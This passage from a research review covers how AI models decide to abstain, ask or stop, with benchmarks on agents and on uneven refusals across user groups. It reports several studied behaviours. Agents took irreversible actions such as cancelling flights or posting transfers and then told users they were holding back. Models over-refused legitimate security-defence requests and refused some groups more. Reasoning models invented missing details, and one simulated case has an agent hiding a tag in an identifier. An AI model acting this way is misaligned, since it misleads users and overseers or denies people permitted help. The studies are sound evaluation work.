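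### A good ranking still needs a threshold

AUROC does not show where to set a threshold, so Bakman and colleagues tested threshold choice separately. They used 500 labelled questions to choose thresholds that should catch a given share of a model's wrong answers, then measured the share they caught among 1,000 new questions. If a developer aims to catch 80% and the threshold catches 70%, the error is 0.10. The table shows the average error over all targets for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with thresholds from three sources.

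| Signal | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Probe on activations | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

Most signals worked well when their thresholds came from the same kind of question they were tested on, but stated confidence still missed its targets by 17 percentage points. The effect of taking thresholds from a different kind of question also depended on the model. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o-mini's thresholds for semantic entropy were slightly more accurate when they came from maths problems than when they came from TriviaQA.

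An instruction to be confident and avoid hesitation also made several scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though typing errors and earlier chat messages hardly affected most scores. Scores based on agreement between answers were less affected by the instruction. A gate that relies on token probabilities could therefore become less accurate because of a line in the prompt that has nothing to do with the request.

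Methods that guarantee a maximum error rate can become too strict to allow any answers when the questions change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports this failure for every method it tested when thresholds set on Natural Questions were applied to TriviaQA. An assistant with such thresholds would avoid wrong answers but be useless, because it would ask about everything. In contrast, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) found that thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers still kept errors near their targets on another.

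Calibration also gets worse when the test questions are in different languages from those used to calibrate the scores. In that situation, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.14 for token probabilities on maths problems. The paper's method, which needs no labelled answers, lowered the error to 0.08.

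More recent models can estimate probabilities from a few examples. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in October 2026 on simulated cases whose true probabilities are known. In one set of cases, an AI agent files a report under an identifier it makes up, and the model must estimate the probability that the agent has hidden a confidential tag in that identifier. In one case the true probability is 0.765, which nobody could know for a real suspect. Each model was first given 25 labelled cases. Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities for hidden tags and loan defaults, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest for decisions to accept or reject academic papers.

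Dai and colleagues then gave more labelled examples to the decision model Jev. Its estimates improved for loans and papers but hardly changed for hidden tags. More data may therefore help less when a gate has to detect concealment, though this result comes from one model and one simulated task.

### Whether models abstain when they should

A model may show signs of uncertainty and still give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models abstain without a separate gate. Its 20 datasets include more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer reliably as written, for example because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or the user's intent is unclear. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know",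 points out that the weight is missing or asks for it.

The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable facts to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference to recall among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025. The language model that judged their replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

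Training models to reason at length made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on maths and science questions, the main subjects of reasoning training. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its answers to solvable problems but not its abstention, which fell on one dataset. The models often wrote in their reasoning that something was missing, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that reasoning models had recognised a problem as unsolvable, even when they did not abstain.

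A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but it is an easy improvement for a developer who cannot retrain the model.

Models abstain least on underspecified questions, where asking the user for clarification would help most. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models. On average, they abstained on 65% of questions with unknown answers and 70% of those with false premises, but on only 28% of underspecified questions, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?" Access to a search tool lowered this last figure to 22%, since a search for the capital of Georgia will always return an answer. More reasoning had little effect in this study. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort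 from low to high reduced its overall abstention on unanswerable questions from 46.6% to 45.4%.

### Training models to abstain or ask

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse the effect of reasoning training in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They first gave people some of the same questions. The 83 participants in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models. The models tended to write more when information was missing, although they usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

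In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues reported results from a reward that discourages reasoning after that point. If a model writes $n$ sentences of reasoning and first mentions missing information in sentence $k$, the reward is

$$r=0.5+0.5\,z-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap in sentence 5, continues to sentence 20 and then abstains earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 6, it earns about 0.92.

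Training four small reasoning models with 4 to 8 billion parameters raised their abstention recall by 17.5 percentage points on average and lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. Their reasoning also became 44% shorter. A simpler reward that penalised all long reasoning lowered accuracy by 9 points.

Rewarding only correct outcomes also improved abstention significantly, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from treating a justified abstention as a success, while the efficiency term mainly saves computing time. The test questions were new but came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt warned the models that information might be missing, so the gain could be smaller with ordinary requests.

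These rewards do not separate asking from abstaining. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) trains a model to choose between answering, asking and abstaining, depending on where the missing information could come from. For example, entitlement to redundancy pay may depend on years of service, which the user knows, so the model should ask. If neither the user nor the available documents can supply the information, the model should abstain.

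Baidya first tried to get this behaviour without training, using systems that search documents before replying. Improving the search did not improve the choice of action, and it raised the hallucination rate from 42.7% to 51.7%. Adding fixed thresholds for warning signs, such as vague wording or conflicting documents, made the system ask in 40% of the cases where it should have, up from 2%, but it chose the right action only 38% of the time.

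In April 2026, Baidya reported that Mistral-7B, after training on 9,000 examples, recognised 58.1% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 13.3% for the system with thresholds and 26% for the simplest search system. The trained model was much worse at asking, with an F1 score of 32.6%, compared with 71.2% for answering and 63.4% for abstaining. It chose correctly in 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of longer conversations, partly because the training setup cut off long inputs and often removed the earlier messages. Users often explain what they mean in those messages, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a model could do with the full conversation.

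A model can also learn to refuse without identifying the problem. To address this, *Abstain-R1*, by Zhai, Liang and Kang, bases part of the reward on whether the model explains what information is missing. A user told only "I can't answer that" may give up, when a reply such as "I need the dog's weight" would have let them fix the request.

### What training does to calibration

The usual practice of rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets 0.1 on average, while an abstention gets nothing. If every abstention, justified or not, gets a fixed reward $a$, guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above $a$. This is Chow's rule with $a=1-c$, so a developer can build the threshold into training by choosing $a$.

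Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention improved in most scenarios after the model learned from example replies and then from preferences between pairs of replies. It got worse after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during the first stage.

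A model that abstains more often is not necessarily better calibrated. Preference training favours replies that people like, and people may like a confident reply even when it is no more likely to be right. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that, before this kind of training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, but they matched less well afterwards.

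A calibration reward scores the stated confidence as well as the answer. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $s$ be the confidence the model states. One such reward is

$$r=z-(s-z)^2$$

If an answer has probability $q$ of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $s$ equals $q$, where it is $q^2$. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. Since $q^2$ rises with $q$, choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the average reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) found that training models with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training with the ordinary reward for correct answers made calibration worse.

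Ordinary training on examples can also leave a model overconfident. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to preserve calibration during such training. When Llama3-8B was trained this way on one set of science questions and tested on three other question sets, its calibration error was 31% lower on average than with the next best method.

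## Experiments with agents that should stop or ask before acting

Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. A careful assistant checks that a window seat is available before cancelling. *AgentAbstain* describes leading models that cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then told the user, who was left without a flight.

An agent that acts through tools makes a new decision before every step and can choose the order of its steps, whereas a classifier makes one decision per request. For example, searching for seats does no harm and shows whether the plan will work, but a cancellation may be impossible to undo. The agent can therefore continue with the harmless steps and hold back only the irreversible one.

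Small error rates also compound when an agent repeatedly decides whether to stop. If a check wrongly stops 2% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 64% of fifty-step tasks that needed no interruption. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a check. At every step, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and it must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. Failing to ask also affects later steps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an unchecked assumption at step two becomes the basis for every later step, and that the agent usually leaves no record of having made it.

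### How long a question stays useful

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a clarification loses its value. They took 84 tasks with one piece of information removed and supplied it at different points, measured against the number of steps the agent needed with full instructions. If $C(t)$ is the share of the actions up to time $t$ that depend on the missing information, they expect the value of learning it to satisfy

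$$V(t)\le V(0)\,(1-C(t))$$

because the agent cannot take those actions back. The table shows how often agents solved tool-use tasks in at least one of three attempts.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to produce (goal) | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Which data to use (input) | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

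Learning the goal 30% of the way through a task brought only about a quarter of the gain from learning it at 10%. Learning which data to use at 90% was worse than never learning it. These figures come from at most 28 combinations of task and model per row. Late answers sometimes helped. In code repair, learning a missing rule at 90% gave a success rate of 68%, compared with 56% without it.

When agents could choose whether to ask, those that asked did so late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

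### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents can tell when to stop. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair. The second differs in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools, which gives the agent a reason to stop. To pass a pair, the agent must do the first task and explicitly refuse or ask for clarification on the second, without taking the action in question.

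An agent that always acts fails the second task in every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability $a$ passes a pair with probability $a(1-a)$, which is at most 25%. The table lists the eight reasons to stop and the average share of pairs the 17 tested models passed.

| Reason to stop | Example | When it appears | Pairs passed |
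|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | The request omits something the tool needs | Before acting | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | The request fits more than one action | Before acting | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | Book the same cabin class and a different one | Before acting | 33% |
| High stakes | Send $5 million from a personal account | Before acting | 36% |
| Missing tool | The agent lacks a verification tool it must use | Before acting | 67% |
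| Tool failure | The traveller check returns an error | During the task | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | One record gives a file's version as 2024, another as 2025 | During the task | 28% |
| New risk | A file turns out to be confidential | During the task | 55% |

The first three reasons concern the user's goal, and the fourth mainly concerns authorisation. The other four mostly test whether the agent notices that it cannot do the job properly, so the overall score only partly measures how well agents judge intent.

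The models range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, from spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, effectively tied with Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Each model tried each task once, which leaves a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. These scores may not describe the stronger models released since.

A model's success at completing tasks did not predict how reliably it stopped when it should. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have done and stopped on 59% of those they should not have done. Within a pair of tasks, a model that completed the first was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the second. Gemini 3 Flash completed the most tasks, 92%, but stopped correctly on only 44%.

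In Horvitz's framework, an irreversible action needs a higher threshold, but the models showed almost no sign of applying one. When they had a reason to stop, they refused or asked in 63% of tasks that would have changed something and in 62% of tasks that required only a report.

### Moving the threshold with a prompt

A model can fail this test because it cannot tell the two kinds of task apart or because its threshold is in the wrong place. *AgentAbstain* separates these with two measures from signal detection theory. Let $h$ be the share of should-stop tasks on which the agent stops, $f$ the share of should-act tasks on which it stops, and $z$ the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

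$$d'=z(h)-z(f),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(h)+z(f)]$$

A higher $d'$ means that the agent distinguishes the tasks better, and a positive $c$ means that it leans towards acting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 distinguish them about equally well ($d'$ = 1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 leans towards acting ($c$ = 0.47) and Opus 4.7 is neutral ($c$ = 0.01).

The researchers then added an instruction to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to stop if it was not.

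| Model | Pairs passed | $d'$ | $c$ | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% → 63% | 1.49 → 1.90 | 0.85 → 0.24 | 5% → 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37% → 58% | 1.32 → 1.80 | 0.76 → 0.40 | 8% → 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% → 51% | 1.73 → 1.77 | 0.01 → −0.65 | 19% → 41% |

With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash beat the best score in the main test, but Opus 4.7 became too cautious. A developer should therefore check whether a model stops too rarely or too often before telling it to be careful. The gains may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers knew all eight reasons to stop when they wrote the instruction.

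### Acting first and objecting afterwards

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have stopped, it acted anyway and then told the user that it was holding back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted $500 transfers after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. A grader that read only the final replies would have passed these runs, but the record of tool calls revealed 98 of them.

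Three models tried to send the $5 million. The transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.

In 74% of the failures on problems that appeared during a task, a tool result had already revealed the problem and the agent went ahead anyway. In another 23% the problem was never revealed, and in 3% the agent acted before it could have known. More evidence would therefore not have prevented most of these failures. Better uncertainty signals would help in the first group only if something made the agent act on them.

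*AgentAbstain* also describes a concurrent benchmark by Luo, Wen and Wang, *Agentic Abstention* (2026). They changed existing shopping, command-line and question-answering tests to make some tasks impossible, then measured whether and how quickly agents stopped. In *AgentAbstain*'s own tests, agents that correctly stopped during a task made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls after the problem appeared, depending on the model.

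### A checkpoint outside the model

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put the gate in the software around the model, where it runs before every tool call. Claude Code's auto mode places a classifier at the same point. Their checkpoint looks for three conditions:

1. **Missing specification.** It blocks the call if a required field is empty, as when a user asks for a bonus for "Sarah" without giving an amount.
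2. **Missing verification.** It queries the system up to five times to confirm whatever the action depends on.
3. **Missing authority.** A separate guard model reads the conversation, but not the agent's reasoning, and judges whether the user has explicitly approved this action.

When an action is blocked, the agent asks for the missing detail, runs one limited check or hands over to a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want the deploying organisation, not the model, to decide which actions need approval.

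They tested the checkpoint on 144 simulated scenarios in personnel and server administration. Something was missing in 120 of them, and the user had supplied everything in the other 24. Each cell below lists the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of authorised tasks completed without needless friction.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
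| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks. The checkpoint blocked the most hazardous actions for every model, though it made Llama less usable. The test favours the checkpoint because the scenarios contain exactly the three gaps it is designed to detect. With 24 authorised tasks, each one also changes the result by about four percentage points.

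Most actions in ordinary use are probably authorised, whereas five in six of these scenarios were hazardous. At GPT-4o's rates, if 10 of 1,000 actions were hazardous, the checkpoint would stop 9 of them and obstruct about 82 of the 990 authorised ones.

### Coding tasks with details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much agents gain by asking questions. GPT-4o shortened 500 real software bug reports, removing much of the detail, and then played a user who had the full report. Agents fixed up to 74% more bugs when required to ask questions than when working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while two older open models reached 54% and 59% of theirs.

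Given a choice, the agents rarely asked questions unless the prompt encouraged it, and Qwen 3 Coder never did. When told that questions were critical to success, Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 18% of the reports that lacked details and asked needlessly on 3% of the complete ones. With milder encouragement, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask on 9% and asked needlessly on 24%. If 100 of 1,000 reports lacked details, Sonnet 4 would ask on 82 of those and 27 of the 900 complete ones, while Sonnet 3.5 would ask on 91 and 216.

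Agents often find gaps in their instructions only after they start work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks. Annotators removed, obscured or contradicted three to five details in each. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A single round of questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

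When given all the information, Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39% and 9%. These drops look larger than the rate at which it missed any single gap, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that independently found each of four gaps 80% of the time would find all four in 41% of tasks. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for finding gaps and asking relevant questions. It solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work.

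Needless questions remain a problem in more recent work. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (November 2026) reports on agents that turn engineering briefs into designs. Letting one agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions on tasks that were already complete. Allowing questions only about details the agent had marked as assumptions removed the needless ones, but also lost three correct results because the agent did not ask about some of those assumptions.

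### Robots with a certified threshold

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early method with a statistical guarantee for deciding whether a robot should act or ask. A language model proposes several next actions and scores them, and conformal prediction keeps those that score above a threshold set using labelled examples. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks a person if several do. The later CICC system applied the same idea to bank customers' requests.

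KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks because a guarantee for each step weakens over a plan with many steps. If the list includes the right action 95% of the time at each step, it does so at all ten steps of a plan only about 60% of the time, assuming independence. For each task, KnowNo uses the lowest score that a correct action receives at any step. The guarantee still holds only if new tasks resemble the labelled ones and the person answers correctly.

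*Explore Until Confident* (Ren and others, 2024) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot has seen enough of a building to answer a question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later tested that system on questions it should have declined. It declined only 27% of them, which suggests that a threshold for when to stop exploring does not identify questions that have no answer. With a detailed prompt about when to abstain, it declined 99.5%, but its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions together was 50%, so it was declining nearly all the answerable ones too.

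Their full benchmark pairs 1,636 such questions with 1,636 answerable ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined 43% of the questions it should have, compared with 91% for people. The gap was widest when a description fitted several objects, as with "What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with two white cabinets. People declined 89% of these questions, while Gemini declined 4%.

### Simulated users and planted gaps

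Models can learn to spot planted ambiguities without understanding them. Wu and colleagues trained a model on their questions, and it identified 83% of those it should decline. It identified just as many when they replaced the pictures with random ones, so it must have learned from how annotators worded the questions. A high score after training on planted ambiguities may be a poor guide to how a model handles requests that nobody edited.

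Researchers deliberately leave out details so that they know what is missing and can measure how much asking for it helps. Vijayvargiya and colleagues excluded naturally vague bug reports because these have no complete version for comparison. But the natural reports contained more code and error messages than the shortened ones, which gives an agent more to work with. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking. A sensible guess often works in practice, so such tests probably overstate the value of a question. Some tests also give the agent a hint. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks Gulati and colleagues used, includes a warning in its prompt that information may be missing.

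The simulated users are also unusually helpful. The one in HiL-Bench supplies the exact missing fact whenever the agent asks about it, and keeps answering no matter how many questions it gets. An agent that does badly with such a user would probably do no better with a real one, but an agent that does well might still ask more questions than people will tolerate.

Tests with planted gaps also don't measure how often real requests are unclear. Wu and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of rooms and write questions for a robot, and 32.4% of the 500 questions were ambiguous or lacked necessary context. This is closer to a natural base rate than the even split between clear and unclear requests in most paired tests, although the participants wrote the questions on request and did not need the answers.

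Newer tests imitate real work more closely. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses tasks based on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), simulated developers give new instructions as the agent works, since people seldom state every requirement at the start. These simulated users have no reason to mislead the agent, so the tests cover unclear goals but not hidden purposes.

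## Tests across languages, dialects and groups of users

Developers usually tune an abstention threshold on one collection of requests and then apply it to everyone. Later users can differ in what they ask for, how often they have a given intent, and what they mean by the same words.

Suppose a developer tunes a calendar assistant on requests from an office where meetings seldom overlap, and a hospital where they often overlap then adopts it. The same message and calendar mean the same thing in both places, but more of the hospital's requests are ambiguous. If the assistant's confidence scores are accurate for each kind of request, the old threshold still works and the assistant asks for clarification more often. If they are accurate only on average, the developer has to recalibrate, because requests that score 0.9 were mostly easy at the office but may be mostly hard at the hospital.

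The base rate of an intent can also change even if people with that intent word their requests the same way. Among people asking about locked phones, thieves may be more common on a forum for second-hand phones than on a helpline for bereaved families. Adjusting the threshold for the new base rate corrects for this, provided that nothing else has changed. Without that adjustment, calibration can get much worse. Hu found that Llama-3.1-8B had an expected calibration error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Half the test items were harmful, so the pooled error was 0.37. If only 5% had been harmful, it would have been about 0.7.

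The same words can mean different things in different dialects. An American who says "table the budget item" usually wants to postpone it, while a British user wants to put it up for discussion. An assistant tuned on American requests would be confidently wrong for British users. Raising the threshold could at best make it ask what the user meant. To act correctly without asking, it would need labelled British requests or some sign of which English the user speaks.

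Audits can mistake differences in the test prompts for differences in how a model treats groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that raw refusal rates exaggerated some gaps between demographic groups, because some groups appear more often in the benchmarks' toxic prompts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. With matched wording, the gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that Black speakers have reclaimed and use with a different meaning. Both papers compare the groups mentioned in a text, not the groups that users belong to.

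### One score for security professionals and the public

Suppose people ask an assistant for code that demonstrates a known security flaw. Of those who ask, 1% of the general public and 0.1% of security professionals have a harmful purpose. In both groups, a classifier flags 80% of the harmful requests and 5% of the honest ones. It gives each flagged request a score of 0.14, which is calibrated for the public. As before, helping a malicious user is 20 times as bad as refusing an honest one, so the gate should hold back a request when the probability of harm is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

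| Per 10,000 requests | General public | Security professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 10 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Honest requests flagged | 495 | 500 |
| Chance that a flagged request is harmful | 14% | 1.6% |
| Harm prevented by holding back flagged requests | 1,600 | 160 |
| Benefit forgone | 495 | 500 |

With one threshold on the raw score, the gate correctly holds back flagged requests from the public but also wrongly holds back those from professionals. Correcting for the professionals' lower base rate reduces their score to 1.6%, which is below the 4.8% threshold, so they get an answer. The developer could instead leave the score alone and raise the professionals' threshold to 34%.

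Either correction requires the gate to identify professionals, and anyone can claim to be one. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3.

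The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or said the user was on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of other requests. The two sets might have differed in other ways, but when Campbell and colleagues removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same requests fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models apparently treated the statements as a warning sign. That would be reasonable if attackers made such statements more often than defenders did, but nobody in this competition data was lying. Among newer models tested by Saebo and colleagues, a legitimate reason made GPT-5.6 Terra more permissive and Claude Opus 5.5 more cautious.

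### How abstaining more can widen a gap

Raising a threshold can reduce the average error rate while increasing the rate for one group. Suppose 900 users have calendars like those the assistant was trained on and 100 do not.

| | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Unsure and right | Unsure and wrong | Accuracy if it always acts | Accuracy if it acts only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
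| Familiar calendars | 720 | 18 | 126 | 36 | 94% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar calendars | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 45% | 40% |
| Everyone | 740 | 48 | 151 | 61 | 89% | 94% |

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They trained classifiers on five datasets of images and text and compared groups within each. Average accuracy rose in all five as the classifiers abstained more. In CelebA, a set of photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy fell for the worst group, meaning the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention. In three other datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. In the fifth, where the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst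 group's from 77% to 95%.

They explain this with the *margin*, which is the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold $\tau$, the classifier abstains on every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most $m$, the accuracy on the remaining cases is

$$A(\tau)=\frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau)+1-F(\tau)}$$

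Raising the threshold $\tau$ removes the uncertain cases in the middle of the distribution, so a group's accuracy then depends on how many cases lie in each tail. The worst-off groups had many confident errors, which remain. Jones and colleagues prove that, for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstaining more always raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and always lowers it if it starts below.

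Confident errors can come from a misleading shortcut. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so an X-ray classifier can learn to detect the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and they may still need treatment.

A group can also fall further behind while its accuracy improves. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made as many right and wrong predictions in total but abstained without regard to group. The real classifiers did worse for the worst-off group. A classifier can do at least as well as the hypothetical one at every threshold only if that group has enough borderline cases for abstention to remove. If the group has a 20% error rate and everyone else has 5%, borderline cases must be at least four times as common in the group as among everyone else.

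Training the classifier to minimise the loss on its worst-performing group, instead of the average loss, largely solved the problem in these tests. Abstaining more then raised accuracy for the worst-off groups too, but this training requires group labels. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* later changed the abstention rule so that the classifier also abstains on predictions that look discriminatory, even if it is confident, and passes them to a person with an explanation. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy but left open whether a classifier abstains fairly, which matters more for an assistant whose abstentions include refusals.

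### Refusals by what users say about themselves

Two 2024 studies found that assistants refused some kinds of user more than others. In one of them, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, each after a short introduction from an invented user. GPT-3.5 refused right-leaning political requests 44% of the time for conservatives and 76% for liberals. It refused left-leaning requests 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. It also refused women more often than men when they asked for dangerous or illegal information, and Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups for every type of request. It treated fans of an American football team as more conservative if that team's supporters were more conservative overall.

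These rates are higher than ordinary users would have seen, because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and not others. ChatGPT wrote only five introductions for each identity. Two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on requests for dangerous or illegal information, so some of the demographic gaps in that category may reflect details of the introductions.

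Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, asked three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of them when the user was a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when it had no information about the user. It sometimes explained that the question was beyond the user's experience. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase in refusals, though all three models were less accurate for these users on the questions about misconceptions.

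*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models and assigned the identity to the model instead of the user. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Newer Qwen models also refused less often than older ones, but Gemma 2 9B refused 13% of the time, far more than earlier Gemma models. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the identity did.

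Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open models to complete 2,219 sentences for users who stated their identity. Qwen 3 never refused. Compared with its rate for a White user, Gemma 3 failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for a Black user and 1.8 points less often for a Singaporean user. Only 38 of its 1,743 failures across all conditions were explicit refusals, and 15 of those were for the White user, more than for any other. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. The gap therefore seems to come more from failures to identify the user's goal than from refusals based on the user's suspected purpose.

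In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm White" or "I'm an immigrant" to 1,154 posts by people describing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most 2% in all but one case, and no model refused marginalised users more often than majority users.

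The models did differ in how they explained the person's distress. On the self-harm posts, Gemini blamed the user's identity without evidence in 8.7% of replies to marginalised users and 0.3% of replies to majority users. The figure was 34% for immigrants. In one example, "financial worries" became "your immigration status". Instructions written with a clinician's help reduced such attributions to below 1% across the six models. Counting refusals would not have revealed these unsupported inferences about users.

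Larger gaps remain where identity could change what a request means. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) swapped the speaker and the target in 48,400 requests to five models. GPT-4o refused more often when a thin speaker targeted fat people than when a fat speaker targeted thin people, with an asymmetry of 43.8%. Grok 4 showed no asymmetry for that pair. None of these newer studies repeats the 2024 tests on a leading model, so they do not show that the gaps found in 2024 have closed.

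### Dialect and language

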